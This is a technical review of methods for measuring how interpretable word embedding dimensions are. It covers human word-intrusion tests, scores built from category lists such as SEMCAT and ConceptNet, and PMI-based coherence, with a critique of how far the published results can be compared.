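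The studies also differ in other ways. Subramanian and colleagues limited the vocabulary to 17,000 frequent words and describe sparse coding in its non-negative form, while the vectors in the 2015 test could have negative values. The test in *Word Equations* started from a different set of dense vectors, called fastText. None of these studies varied length, penalty settings, vocabulary or sign one at a time in a human test, so their effects cannot be separated.

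The dense vectors had a precision of 57 percent in the first test, but only 23 and 26 percent in the test by Subramanian and colleagues, and 31 percent for fastText in *Word Equations*. The settings for sparse coding can't explain the drop, because they don't affect dense vectors. The low scores come from crowd workers and from dimensions that weren't selected for high variance. The 57 percent comes from high-variance dimensions and three judges about whom the paper gives no details. Either difference could matter, and the later studies changed both at once. The 57 percent is also an average, which the two smaller sets of vectors may have raised.

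SPINE scored lower on other data. In *SEMIE*, Gupta and Rao (2021) trained word2vec vectors on three smaller collections: news articles, complaints about cars, and questions and answers from a website. They converted the vectors with SPINE and sparse coding, using the recommended penalty settings and ten times the original number of dimensions, for a total of 1,030 to 1,390. Three judges then answered five-word items for 100 random dimensions of each embedding. SPINE's precision was 32.67 percent on news, 25.67 on cars and 24.33 on questions, while sparse coding's was 21.67, 29.67 and 34.00. Both methods averaged about 28 percent, compared with a chance level of 20 percent, so SPINE's earlier lead of 33 to 40 points had disappeared.

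The small collections probably gave both methods poorer vectors to work with. The vocabularies were also larger, with about 46,000 to 132,000 words, many of them presumably rare. Gupta and Rao's own method for improving the vectors, which inserts category names into the training text, changed precision by less than 7 points in every case.

| Study | Dimensions after conversion | Dense | Sparse coding | SPINE |
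|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | 500 to 3,000 | 57% | 71% | not tested |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 1,000 | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 1,000 | 26% | 42% | 75% |
| *Word Equations* | 3,000 | 31% | 77% | not tested |
| Gupta and Rao | 1,030 to 1,390 | not reported | 22% to 34% | 24% to 33% |

A precision score depends on the vocabulary, the sampled dimensions, the judges and the scoring rule as well as on the embedding, so comparing scores down a column of this table does not show which embedding is most interpretable. Comparisons across a row are much safer because most of these other factors are the same for every method within one study. They can still mislead if one method has unsuitable settings, as sparse coding may have had in the test by Subramanian and colleagues.

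Subtracting each study's dense score does not make the studies comparable. Sparse coding improved on the dense vectors by 14 points in the first study, by 5 and 16 points in the second, and by 46 points in *Word Equations*. To show that a new method beats an old one, a researcher has to give the old method suitable settings and test both with the same judges.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Workers often agreed on a wrong word for the GloVe dimensions, yet Subramanian and colleagues presented the higher agreement on SPINE as further evidence that its dimensions were coherent. The table below gives agreement and precision for all six embeddings. The last column is precision divided by the share of items on which at least two workers agreed. This is an upper limit on how often an agreed answer was right, because precision includes some correct answers that were chosen at random after three-way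 splits.

| Embedding | At least two agree | All three agree | Agreed answer right, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76% | 22% | 30% |
| Sparse coding on GloVe | 74% | 21% | 38% |
| SPINE on GloVe | 83% | 47% | 82% |
| word2vec | 77% | 18% | 34% |
| Sparse coding on word2vec | 79% | 28% | 53% |
| SPINE on word2vec | 91% | 48% | 82% |
| Random guessing | 52% | 4% | 38% |

This limit can be loose. With random guessing (last row), only 20 percent of agreed answers are right, but the many three-way splits raise the limit to 38 percent.

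Agreement was well above chance for every embedding, including those whose precision was close to chance. Converting the GloVe vectors with SPINE tripled precision but raised the share of items with some agreement only from 76 to 83 percent. Sparse coding on GloVe had slightly higher precision than GloVe itself but slightly less agreement. Unanimous agreement separated SPINE from the others more clearly, but it doesn't measure whether the workers chose the intruder.

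A simple model shows how much of this agreement could come from pairs of related words, such as *algorithms* and *computational* in a GloVe dimension that also includes *kashmir* and *heat*.

Workers can answer carefully, agree far more often than guessers, and still score at the chance level. This would happen if three judges noticed the same pair in every list of five words and each chose the intruder at random from the other three. At least two judges would agree 78 percent of the time, close to the 76 and 77 percent observed for the dense vectors. If the intruder were as likely as any other word to be in the pair, it would be among the remaining three words 60 percent of the time, and the judges' precision would be exactly 20 percent. However, this model predicts unanimous agreement on only 11 percent of items, compared with the observed 22 and 18 percent, so judges must favor one word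 more strongly in some lists.

High agreement among judges is evidence that they responded to the same feature of a list, but it shows that the dimension has a theme only if they agree on the intruder.

### Showing judges the dimension's label

Most methods leave dimensions without names, so someone has to look at the top words and work out what they share. *Word Equations* proposes a form of sparse coding that names them automatically. Its dictionary consists of the dense vectors of 3,000 ordinary words and 11 vectors for grammatical properties, such as being a noun, rather than learned entries. Each word then becomes a weighted sum of these vectors. The sum for *carbon* includes 0.79 × *nitrogen*, 0.30 × *fossil* and 0.13 × *wood*, plus smaller terms and grammatical ones.

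The intrusion test compared how workers did on these dimensions with and without the dimensions' labels as hints. One sample item was *beetle, insect, devote, bee, ants*, with the hint *ant*.

| Condition | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| fastText (dense) | 31% | 27% to 34% |
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 77% | 74% to 80% |
| Sparse coding with a dictionary of words | 80% | 77% to 83% |
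| Sparse coding with a dictionary of words, label shown | 84% | 81% to 86% |

The label raised accuracy by 4 points (*p* = 0.040), meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 4 percent of the time if labels had no effect. The 3-point difference between the learned and word dictionaries could be due to chance. *Word Equations* reports a significant advantage over the learned dictionary (*p* = 0.00055) only when workers saw the labels, so that comparison mixes the effects of the embedding and the label.

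The evidence that the hint had an effect is also weaker than the *p*-value suggests. The published intervals and *p*-values all match a calculation with roughly 750 independent answers per condition. Three workers answered each item, so these may be answers to only about 250 items. Answers to the same item are not independent, because an easy item is easy for all three workers. If the calculation ignored this, the intervals are too narrow, and a result that only just reaches the 0.05 threshold might not reach it after correction. Using the same items with and without the hint would allow a more sensitive comparison.

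If the gain is real, the hint helped with about a fifth of the items that workers would otherwise have missed. The labels may be good descriptions, which would let workers check each word against a given theme instead of having to discover one. But a label is also an extra related word. The hint *ant* adds little to a list that already contains *ants* and *insect*, beyond confirming that the list is about insects. Replacing the label with the dimension's fifth top word would test this second explanation. If accuracy rose by the same amount, the benefit would come from the extra example rather than from the name.

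A coherent dimension can still have a poor label. The dimension labelled *shall* has the top words *henceforth, herein, hereafter, thereof* and *hereby*, which share a formal, old-fashioned tone. Judges could easily find an intruder among them without the label, but someone shown only the label would probably not guess the theme. The version without hints therefore measures how well the top words fit together, while the version with hints also depends on how well the label fits them.

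### Letting judges hesitate

When judges must pick one intruder, a confident answer looks the same as a guess. In *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022) let judges express doubt by marking each word with a plus for a clear intruder, a plus-minus for a possible one, or a minus for a word that probably belonged.

The researchers trained three embeddings on French news from 1987 to 2007, which contained 330 million words and a vocabulary of 323,000. One was SPINE with 1,000 dimensions, trained on word2vec vectors. The other two came from their own method, SINr, which builds a network in which words are nodes and links record how often two words occur together, then finds groups of closely connected words. Each group becomes a dimension, and a word's value on it depends on how strongly the word is connected to that group. SINr-1 had 22,807 dimensions and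 SINr-2 had 4,708. SINr took 1.0 to 1.3 hours to train, compared with 17.2 hours for word2vec and SPINE together.

Each item had only three top words and one intruder, so the chance level for a forced choice would be 25 percent. The researchers sampled 200 dimensions from each embedding. The judges were 19 master's students in language processing, who did not know which embedding an item came from. Each completed 99 items within an hour, for 1,881 answers in total. The table below separates the paper's cumulative percentages into individual outcomes.

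| Judge's answer | SPINE | SINr-1 | SINr-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, and right | 36% | 31% | 35% |
| Hesitated between the intruder and another word | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| Found all four words consistent | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Sure, but wrong | 14% | 18% | 12% |
| Hesitated between two wrong words | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Found no consistency | 19% | 14% | 15% |

SPINE's strict score of 36 percent is less than half the 74.83 percent that Subramanian and colleagues found on word2vec. Part of the difference comes from the answer format. Judges were sure of their answer on half of the SPINE items, and were right on 72 percent of those. They received no credit for the other half under the strict rule, but would have answered some of those correctly by luck if they had been forced to choose. If they had picked one word whenever they hesitated between two, and guessed whenever they had no preference,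 they would have found about 51 percent of SPINE's intruders. The same estimate is 47 percent for SINr-1 and 52 percent for SINr-2. The format may therefore account for about 15 of the 39 points between the two SPINE scores.

Prouteau and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to their vocabulary, which was more than twenty times the size of the one in the earlier test. They argue that a large vocabulary gives a more realistic picture than a short list of frequent words. It could plausibly lower the scores, since a word that occurs only ten times can have an unreliable vector and still rank near the top of a dimension. But they did not repeat the test with a small vocabulary. The language, text preparation, judges, number of top words and scoring rule also differed from the earlier test, so the effect of vocabulary remains unclear.

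The comparison between SPINE and SINr is more reliable because it uses the same judges and vocabulary, but it has limits. The researchers sampled SPINE's dimensions uniformly but favoured SINr dimensions with more non-zero words, so SINr's scores describe its larger groups best. The paper suggests that SINr-2 is more interpretable than SINr-1, but the 4-point difference in their strict scores is within the margin of error for samples of 200 dimensions. In three of the four SINr items that the paper prints, the intruder is a verb among nouns, such as *garder* ("to keep") beside *Intel, microprocesseur* and *processeur*, so judges could have identified it by grammar alone.

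The extra marks are still useful because they distinguish failures that a forced choice would count as the same. If a judge finds no consistency, the dimension is probably unreadable, but if the judge finds all four words consistent, the intruder probably happens to fit. The marks also complicate agreement. SINr-2 had the lowest rate of agreement among three judges, at 13 percent compared with 21 percent for SPINE, although its strict score was almost the same. Prouteau and colleagues think this may be because judges hesitated more often on SINr-2, which allows more combinations of marks.

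*From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* appears to report the same experiment again in 2024, without SINr-1. The number of judges and all the percentages are the same, but the explanation of the marks differs slightly: judges give every word a minus when the whole list seems coherent. The paper also compares a score of 62 percent for SINr-2 with the 26 percent that Subramanian and colleagues found for word2vec. The 62 percent includes cases of hesitation and complete consistency as well as correct answers.

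Those two figures measure different things. Under the lenient rule, a judge who marked two random words as possible intruders on every item would score 50 percent. The students marked two words less often than that, but they would still have scored about 32 percent by marking at random in the same proportions. The strict score of 35 percent is closer to what the earlier test measured, but it isn't comparable to the 26 percent either, because the tests differed in many other ways. Neither French paper tested the original dense vectors, so the papers don't show how much SPINE or SINr improved on those vectors.

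Such comparisons can also influence which methods researchers choose. Prouteau and colleagues used SPINE as their baseline partly because, they write, earlier work had shown it to be more interpretable than sparse coding and NNSE. But Subramanian and colleagues had not tested NNSE. In the 2012 test, NNSE scored 85.67 percent with 1,000 dimensions, higher than either of SPINE's scores, but that comparison is no more valid because the 2012 test used six-word lists and different data.

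Retraining may also change the results. In a separate experiment on English text, *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* compared ten trained copies of each model. More than 80 percent of a word's nearest neighbours usually changed between two copies of SPINE, compared with 38 to 50 percent for word2vec and less for SINr. A readable dimension in one copy of SPINE may therefore have no close counterpart in another. The average precision could still be stable, but checking this would require human tests on several copies, and the studies above appear to have tested only one copy per setting.

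## Scores computed from lists of semantic categories

Word intrusion tests need new human judgments for every embedding. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* proposes replacing the judges with a fixed collection of word lists, such as lists of animals or metals. Once the lists exist, a program can score any number of English embeddings with almost no extra work.

The other motive is the paper's complaint that the test gives only a yes-or-no decision about each dimension. This complaint applies more to majority voting than to the 2009 formula. But even with that formula, three judges can produce only four scores, so a finer scale would help in comparing dimensions.

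The method assumes that people interpret a dimension by trying to fit its most extreme words into a group. If a dataset held every group that people could form, a program could check whether those words occur together in one of them. No dataset can hold every such group, because people can group words by almost any property. The paper's examples include *sun, lemon* and *honey*, which share a colour, and *snail, tractor* and *tortoise*, which are all slow. The paper therefore claims only that a large enough set of categories should approximate human judgment well.

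### SEMCAT and HyperLex

The dataset built for this purpose is SEMCAT, short for "semantic categories". The researchers started with 168 word lists from a website for schoolchildren and teachers. They removed words grouped only by part of speech or as compound words, and lists they considered too specific, such as one on good luck symbols. They also dropped every word outside the 50,000 most frequent in English Wikipedia. This left 110 categories and 6,559 different words, with an average of 91 per category.

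Many of the categories contain words that relate to their topic in different ways. The cooking list includes an action (*bake*), a piece of equipment (*grill*) and an ingredient (*oil*). This mix is useful because an interpretable dimension may also combine all three.

Earlier work used HyperLex, a dataset of words and the broader classes they belong to, such as *bed* and *furniture*. In *Elucidating Conceptual Properties from Word Embeddings*, Jang and Myaeng (2017) looked for dimensions that strongly indicate a property of a word. They used NNSE, the sparse embedding of Murphy and colleagues, and measured how strongly a dimension represented a category by averaging the values of the category's words on that dimension. An average above a threshold counted as a match.

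*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* argues that HyperLex is too limited for a broad analysis. The dataset has 1,399 categories but only 1,752 different words, and about two words per category are too few to represent a category such as furniture well. It also covers only one kind of relation.

Simple averages also work badly on dense embeddings, because each dimension has its own typical level. In the GloVe embedding that the researchers trained, words for jobs averaged 0.38 on one dimension, where the whole vocabulary averaged 0.37, and 0.44 on another, where the vocabulary averaged −0.05. The two job averages are similar, but only the second is far above the vocabulary average, so it is much more informative.

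### How the score works

The SEMCAT score uses the order of the words on a dimension, not their values. For dimension *i* and a category *j* with nⱼ words, the score at the high end is:

IS⁺(i, j) = 100 × |Sⱼ ∩ Vᵢ⁺(λnⱼ)| / nⱼ

Here Sⱼ is the set of words in the category, and Vᵢ⁺(λnⱼ) is the set of the λnⱼ highest-ranked words on the dimension. The formula gives the percentage of the category's words that appear in that set. IS⁻(i, j) is the same percentage for the lowest-ranked words. Three steps then lead to a score for the whole embedding:

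1. For each category, keep the larger of the two percentages.
2. For each dimension, keep the result for the best category.
3. Average these results over all dimensions.

The parameter λ controls how strict the score is. Suppose a category has 20 words and λ is 5. The program searches the dimension's top 100 words and finds 8 from the category, or 40 percent of its 20 words. It finds 3 in the bottom 100, or 15 percent. The category's score is the higher of the two, 40. If no other category scores higher, the dimension also scores 40. With λ set to 1, the program would search only the top and bottom 20 words.

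The paper recommends λ = 5. At that setting a dimension can score 100 even if four fifths of the words searched lie outside the category. In the example, 92 of the top 100 words don't belong to the category, and the eight that do could all rank below fiftieth. A judge who saw only the top five words might then find nothing in common among them. For a category of average size, the program searches 455 words at each end. The score therefore measures how strongly a category's words cluster towards one end of a dimension, whereas the usual intrusion test uses only the top four or five words.

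### The score of a random embedding

An embedding that the researchers filled with random numbers scored 5.1 rather than zero at λ = 5. Most of that score comes from choosing the best category after looking at the results.

Keeping the best of many results raises the score of a random ranking. In a random ranking of 50,000 words, any given word has a 0.91 percent chance of being among the top 455, so a 91-word category has an expected score of only 0.9 at one end. But the program checks 110 categories at both ends and keeps the best of the 220 results. By a rough calculation, if every category had 91 words and the results were independent, the best result would include about 4.2 of its category's words on average, for a score of 4.6. That is close to the published 5.1. With 30 categories, the same calculation gives 3.8, compared with a published 4.3.

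Chance affects scores more when categories are small, because each word counts for more. The researchers tested this by keeping only the 40 percent of each category's words closest to the category's centre. The random embedding's score rose from 5.1 to 6.7 while GloVe's fell from 12.0 to 8.9, so the gap between them shrank from 6.9 points to 2.2.

HyperLex would be far worse for this purpose. For a two-word category, the program would search the ten words at each end of a dimension, and finding one of the two would give a score of 50. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words included all of HyperLex's words, about half of all random dimensions would have at least one of them among those twenty words. These chance matches are a stronger reason to use large categories than the general complaint that two words are too few.

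### A separate measure of how categories are encoded

The same paper contains a second measure, the Bhattacharyya distance, which it uses to study where an embedding stores information about each category. It compares the values of the category's words on a dimension with the values of all other words. If both sets of values follow a normal distribution, the distance is:

W = ¼ ln[ ¼ (σₚ²/σ_q² + σ_q²/σₚ² + 2) ] + ¼ (μₚ − μ_q)² / (σₚ² + σ_q²)

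The category's words have mean μₚ and standard deviation σₚ, and the other words have mean μ_q and standard deviation σ_q. The distance is zero when the means and the standard deviations match. The first term grows as the standard deviations become more unequal, and the second grows as the means move apart. A statistical test found no departure from a normal distribution on 255 of GloVe's 300 dimensions, and the other 45 were close to normal.

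The distance can be large where the SEMCAT score is low. On one GloVe dimension, words about cars averaged −0.08, almost the same as the vocabulary average of −0.04, but their standard deviation was only 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the vocabulary. The distance is about 0.16, nearly all of it from the first term. That is about a quarter of the largest distance in the paper for any category and dimension, 0.63. The car words lie near the middle of the ranking, so neither the SEMCAT score nor an intrusion test would detect them.

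The distances show that GloVe spreads most categories over many dimensions. One dimension mainly separates words for the sciences, another separates housing, rooms and sciences, and a third separates many categories weakly. The metals category had the largest total distance over all dimensions because it is small and its words are similar. The pirate category, whose words are scattered, had the smallest total distance.

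The researchers used these distances to build a new embedding. They did not use them as the interpretability score because the distances have no upper limit and are not on a linear scale, so an increase from 10 to 30 need not mean the same improvement as one from 30 to 50.

### GloVe and the category-based embeddings

The new embedding has 110 dimensions, one for each category. To compute a word's value for a category, the researchers rescaled every GloVe dimension to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then added up the word's values on those dimensions, weighting each by the category's Bhattacharyya distance on that dimension. The weight was negative where the category's words had lower values than the other words. The absolute values of each category's weights sum to 1. For comparison, they built a simpler version that weights each GloVe dimension by the average value of the category's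 words on it.

The table below gives the scores at λ = 5 when the program used all 110 categories and when it used random selections of 30 and 70.

| Embedding | 30 categories | 70 categories | 110 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| GloVe | 8.4 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| Weighted by category averages | 30.3 | 43.4 | 51.5 |
| Weighted by Bhattacharyya distances | 38.9 | 59.0 | 71.3 |

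GloVe scores low, which agrees with the human tests, where judges did little better than chance on its dimensions. Its score is still more than twice the random baseline, so the dimensions are not pure noise.

The score of 71.3 is weak evidence of interpretability in general, because the researchers built the embedding from the same categories that the program used to score it. A separate test in the paper avoids this problem. The researchers computed the weights from 60 percent of each category's words and checked how many of the other 40 percent ranked near the top of the matching dimension. The Bhattacharyya weights again did better than the category averages. Keeping only the 25 largest Bhattacharyya weights for each category was enough to beat the category averages with any number of weights.

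Even the embedding built from SEMCAT scores well below 100. Some categories contain words that are used too differently to rank together, and one low-ranked word in a 20-word category lowers the score by 5 points. In practice, a perfectly readable dimension may therefore score below 100.

### Training dimensions to match concepts

Three of the same researchers later helped change how an embedding learns, so that each dimension would have a chosen meaning from the start. *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (Şenel, Utlu and colleagues, 2018) assigned each of GloVe's 300 dimensions a different group of words from Roget's Thesaurus, covering concepts such as government, warfare and food.

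GloVe normally learns vectors whose products match how often words occur together. The new method keeps this objective and adds a penalty for each word in a concept group. The penalty is proportional to g(x), where *x* is the word's value on the concept's dimension:

g(x) = ½ e^(−2x) if x < 0.5, and 1/(4ex) otherwise

Raising a word's value from 0 to 0.5 reduces g from 0.50 to 0.18, and further increases reduce g by smaller amounts. Training therefore raises the values of the group's words without forcing them to grow indefinitely.

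The penalty acts directly on only about 33,000 of the embedding's roughly 90 million numbers. Other words move because they occur in contexts similar to those of the words in the thesaurus groups. On the warfare dimension, *army* and *soldiers* rank high although neither was in the thesaurus group. The same process can also raise the wrong words. *Warsaw* and *Kraków* rank high on the taste dimension because *polish*, which belongs there in the sense of refinement, is also a nationality.

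The new embedding did about as well as plain GloVe on tests of word analogies and slightly better on tests of word similarity. To measure interpretability, Şenel and colleagues used a modified SEMCAT score. The original score treats narrow themes harshly: if a dimension's top words are 15 dogs and the animal category has 150 words, those dogs contribute only 10 points. The new version therefore lets the program treat a category as if it had fewer words:

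IS⁺(i, j) = max over n from n_min to nⱼ of 100 × |Sⱼ ∩ Vᵢ⁺(λn)| / n

With n_min = 5 and λ = 5, the program can search only the top 25 words and divide the number of category words it finds by 5. Three animals among those 25 words would give a score of 60, and eight would give 160, so scores can exceed 100.

The modified score is never lower than the original, and its random baseline is much higher. SEMCAT's words make up about 13 percent of a 50,000-word vocabulary, so at least one almost always appears in the top or bottom 25 words of a random dimension. With n_min = 5, that one word is enough for a score of 20. By the same reasoning, the baseline for n_min = 10 is 10 or more. The table gives the published scores for both settings.

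| Embedding | n_min = 5 | n_min = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.2 | 19.2 |
| GloVe compared with 300 random words | 47.6 | 33.8 |
| GloVe compared with the averages of the 300 thesaurus groups | 65.0 | 54.0 |
| GloVe trained towards the thesaurus groups | 65.2 | 45.9 |

GloVe's 29.2 is thus at most about 9 points above the score for random numbers, and it does not show an improvement on the 12.0 in the earlier paper. The middle rows are simple alternatives to the new training method. In the second row, each dimension records how well a word's vector matches that of one randomly chosen word. This needs no thesaurus, yet it gives half of the 36-point gain over GloVe. The third row uses the average vectors of the thesaurus groups instead of the random words, and does as well as the new training method at n_min = 5 and better at n_min = 10. However, both alternatives severely damage the embedding.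 Accuracy on analogies about meaning falls from 79 percent to 3 and 12 percent, whereas the new training method reaches 80 percent.

Şenel and colleagues also scored five published alternatives, including SPINE, sparse coding and a rotated version of GloVe. The new embedding had the highest score for every n_min from 5 to 20, and its lead was largest at low values.

### The five-person intrusion test

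To check the result with people, Şenel and colleagues ran an intrusion test on plain GloVe and the new embedding. They made one item for each dimension of both embeddings, 600 in total, and mixed the items so that participants could not tell which embedding each came from. Each item had four top words and one intruder. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 300, where random guessing would average 60.

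| Participant | GloVe | Trained towards concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 212 |
| 2 | 88 | 170 |
| 3 | 82 | 207 |
| 4 | 78 | 229 |
| 5 | 97 | 242 |
| Average | 85 (28%) | 212 (71%) |

These are individual scores, with no majority vote. All five participants did better on the new embedding, by 82 to 151 items, so the improvement does not depend on one unusually able judge. Scores on the same items ranged from 57 to 81 percent, so a score can depend a lot on who takes the test.

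The description of the items does not include the rule that an intruder must rank high on another dimension, so some intruders may have been obscure enough to stand out. This is unlikely to explain the improvement, because it would have made the GloVe items easier too, and participants found only 28 percent of the intruders in those items.

### Training on one list and scoring on another

The new embedding was trained on human-made groups of words and then scored automatically against other human-made groups, from SEMCAT, which looks circular. Şenel and colleagues acknowledge that some dimensions should score higher because their concepts also appear in SEMCAT. They argue that the two sets of groups are nonetheless independent, since the training groups come from Roget's Thesaurus and SEMCAT comes from a different source.

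This rules out the crudest form of circularity, in which the scoring program checks for the same words used in training. But independent lists still overlap, because anyone who sorts everyday English words by subject is likely to put *bread* in a group for food. The papers do not report how many of SEMCAT's words also appear in the matching thesaurus groups. One could test the effect of this overlap directly by removing the shared words from SEMCAT and scoring the embedding again. If the score stayed high, the dimensions would also represent related words that were not assigned to them in training.

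The high score can be correct despite the overlap. A dimension that training has filled with words about food is interpretable, and the participants' success confirms that training made many dimensions easier to interpret. Their results largely resolve the objection to the comparison with plain GloVe.

The participants did not judge SPINE, sparse coding or the other alternatives, so their judgments do not show whether people would find those methods' dimensions less readable. Those methods are not given a list of subjects to learn, so their readable dimensions may have themes that SEMCAT lacks. A category-based score therefore puts them at a disadvantage against a method that starts with a thesaurus, even if people would find both equally readable.

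### Matching dimensions to a knowledge base

A much larger set of categories reduces the risk of missing a theme. *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings* (Balogh, Berend and colleagues, 2020) used ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge that links words and phrases in statements such as "a lemon is sour". The researchers treated a phrase as a concept if it appeared at the end of more than 40 such links. They describe ConceptNet as larger and richer than SEMCAT but also noisier.

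They converted 300-dimensional GloVe vectors into 1,000-dimensional sparse embeddings in three ways. The first used sparse coding with a learned dictionary, the second used the centres of 1,000 clusters of word vectors as the dictionary, and the third used actual word vectors chosen to be as unrelated to one another as possible.

To label a dimension, a program compares the words that have a non-zero value on it with the words that ConceptNet links to each concept. The strength of the match between concept *c* and dimension *b* is:

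NPPMI(c, b) = max( 0, ln[ P(c, b) / (P(c)P(b)) ] / −ln P(c, b) )

P(c) is the share of words linked to the concept, P(b) is the share with a non-zero value on the dimension, and P(c, b) is the share with both. Suppose a concept covers 1 percent of the words and a dimension covers 5 percent. If they were unrelated, 0.05 percent of the words would have both. If the actual figure is 0.5 percent, ten times as many, the match is ln 10 / −ln 0.005, or 0.43. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance. The dimension is assigned the concept with the highest value, along with any very similar concepts.

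The program made these assignments using 60 percent of each concept's words. On average, 45 to 50 percent of a concept's remaining words had a non-zero value on at least one dimension assigned to it. A stricter measure combined this coverage, calculated for single dimensions, with how highly the concept's words ranked among a dimension's top 50. A dimension with no matching concept counts as zero in the ranking part. The three embeddings scored only 0.07 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

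Balogh and colleagues also measured coherence without choosing a concept. For each dimension they took ten top words and ten random words with a value of zero, and searched ConceptNet for short chains of links between the words in each set. The chains between top words were shorter on average in 66 to 73 percent of the dimensions, depending on the embedding. For a dimension with top words such as *maize, crops, wheat* and *grain*, chains averaged 1.87 links between top words and 3.96 between random words. For a dimension whose top words included *contiguity, plume, maghreb* and *tchaikovsky*, the averages were 4.04 and 3.64.

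This measure does not require a single category to fit the whole dimension, but ambiguous words can create misleadingly short chains between unrelated words. For example, the chain from *trad* to *volcanologist* goes through *music*, *rock*, and the French word for geology.

Dimensions with shorter chains also tended to match their assigned concepts better, with correlations between −0.53 and −0.60. This gives both measures some support, but they are not independent because both rely on ConceptNet. Words with many links in the database are likely to have short chains and match a concept, while words with few links may score badly on both measures even if people see what they have in common.

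### When no category fits

The main objection to all these scores is that a dimension can have a clear theme that no list covers. The dimension of formal words such as *henceforth* and *hereby* in *Word Equations* is probably an example, because lists made for teaching vocabulary by subject are unlikely to have a category for tone. Unless its words matched another list by chance, such a dimension would score about as low as random numbers.

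Using a resource as large as ConceptNet does not remove the problem. In the study by Balogh and colleagues, one dimension had the top words *porgy, tchaikovsky, bluebeard, falstaff* and *ariadne*. The program labelled it Greek mythology, although the researchers note that the words have more to do with opera. Another dimension, labelled law, began with *waiver, retroactive, infielder, waive* and *signed*, which look more like words about baseball players' contracts. A coherent dimension looks incoherent if it is given the wrong label and matches that label only weakly.

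The results in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* can be used to estimate how much a dimension's score drops when its category is missing from the list. The embedding built from Bhattacharyya distances has one dimension for each of the 110 categories. It scored 71.3 when the program used all of them, but the same embedding scored 38.9 when the program used only 30. If the 30 dimensions whose categories remained still averaged 71.3, the other 80 must have averaged about 27, so a typical dimension lost more than half of its score when its own category was removed. Its score stayed well above the random baseline only because related categories still matched some of its words.

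The paper argues that SEMCAT's size is not a serious limitation, because GloVe's score rises less and less as categories are added. It rose by 1.4 points between 30 and 50 categories, but by only 0.6 between 90 and 110. However, the added categories all came from the same source. The experiment suggests that another list of the same kind would change little, but it can't show the effect of adding kinds of theme that the source never covered, such as tone. GloVe is also a poor embedding for this test, since judges find so few of its dimensions readable.

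A score far above the random baseline shows that many words from a human-made category are at one end of a dimension, although a researcher should still check that the first few words belong to that category. A low score is weaker evidence because it may mean that the dimension has no theme, that its theme is missing from the lists, or that its theme is much narrower than the nearest category. Reading the top words of low-scoring dimensions would help to separate these cases, but it would require some of the human work that the lists were meant to save.

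## Scores computed from word statistics and vector distances

Two other kinds of score need neither category lists nor judges. One measures how often a dimension's top words occur together in a large body of text, and the other measures how close the words' vectors are to each other.

### Pointwise mutual information

Researchers call the first kind of score topic coherence, because they developed it for topic models. A program moves a window of fixed length through a reference corpus and counts how many positions of the window contain each word and each pair of words. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares a pair's count with the count to expect if the two words were unrelated:

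PMI(a, b) = ln[ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ]

P(a) is the fraction of windows that contain word *a*, and P(a, b) is the fraction that contain both *a* and *b*. Suppose *violin* and *cello* each occur in 1,000 of a million windows. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in about one window. If they actually occur together in 100, their PMI is ln 100, or about 4.6. PMI is zero for unrelated words and negative for words that occur together less often than expected by chance.

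PMI favours rare words. Suppose two more common words each occur in 10,000 windows and share 1,000. A tenth of each word's windows contain the other word, just as with *violin* and *cello*, but by chance alone these two would share 100 windows, so their PMI is only ln 10, or 2.3. Normalised PMI (NPMI) reduces the difference by dividing by the highest PMI that a pair with the same number of shared windows could have:

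NPMI(a, b) = PMI(a, b) / −ln P(a, b)

This gives 0.50 for the rare pair and 0.33 for the common pair. NPMI ranges from −1 for words that never occur together to 1 for words that only occur together.

The coherence of a topic is the sum or average of the scores for all pairs of its top words. Lau and colleagues found that the choice between PMI and NPMI affects how closely coherence matches human ratings. Human raters gave perfect marks to both the topic *cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor* and the topic *city, county, district, population, town*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the PMI scores of these topics were 0.61 and 0.34, while their NPMI scores were 0.59 and 0.52. *City* occurs 22 million times in the reference corpus and *cell* only 1.1 million times. When the researchers averaged the scores within each of nine topic models of Wikipedia articles, the correlation with human ratings was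 0.903 for NPMI and 0.490 for PMI.

### A program that picks the intruder

Coherence scores a list without an intruder. Lau and colleagues also automated the intrusion test itself, using the items from the 2009 experiment by Chang and colleagues. For each of the six words in an item, their program computes three numbers from a reference corpus:

- the sum of the word's PMI with the other five words
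- the sum of the probabilities of seeing the word, given each of the others
- the sum of the probabilities of seeing each of the others, given the word

A ranking support vector machine, a program that learns from examples how to rank items, then combines the three numbers to pick the word most likely to be the intruder. Training it requires no human answers, because whoever builds an item knows which word is the intruder. The program's precision for a topic is its success rate over the slightly different lists that the eight judges saw.

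The reference corpora were 3.3 million Wikipedia articles and 1.2 million *New York Times* articles. The table shows how closely the program's precision followed the human precision, first for averages over whole models and then for single topics.

| Topics from | Reference corpus | Correlation per model | Correlation per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 0.947 | 0.554 |
| Wikipedia | *New York Times* | 0.801 | 0.622 |
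| *New York Times* | *New York Times* | 0.913 | 0.602 |
| *New York Times* | Wikipedia | 0.811 | 0.638 |

The program is much better at comparing models than at comparing topics, since errors on single topics partly cancel out in an average. But each model-level correlation is computed from only nine models, which aren't independent because they are three methods at three sizes. Even if they were independent, a correlation of 0.801 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.96.

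For single topics, the ranker's correlation of 0.6 is further from perfect than agreement between human judges suggests. The scores of two groups of judges had correlations of 0.735 and 0.770 with each other, but a program could exceed these figures because its scores need not contain random error, as both groups' scores do. If the eight-judge scores are about as reliable as those of the two groups, a program that returned each topic's true precision would have a correlation of about 0.86 to 0.88 with them (the square roots of 0.735 and 0.770).

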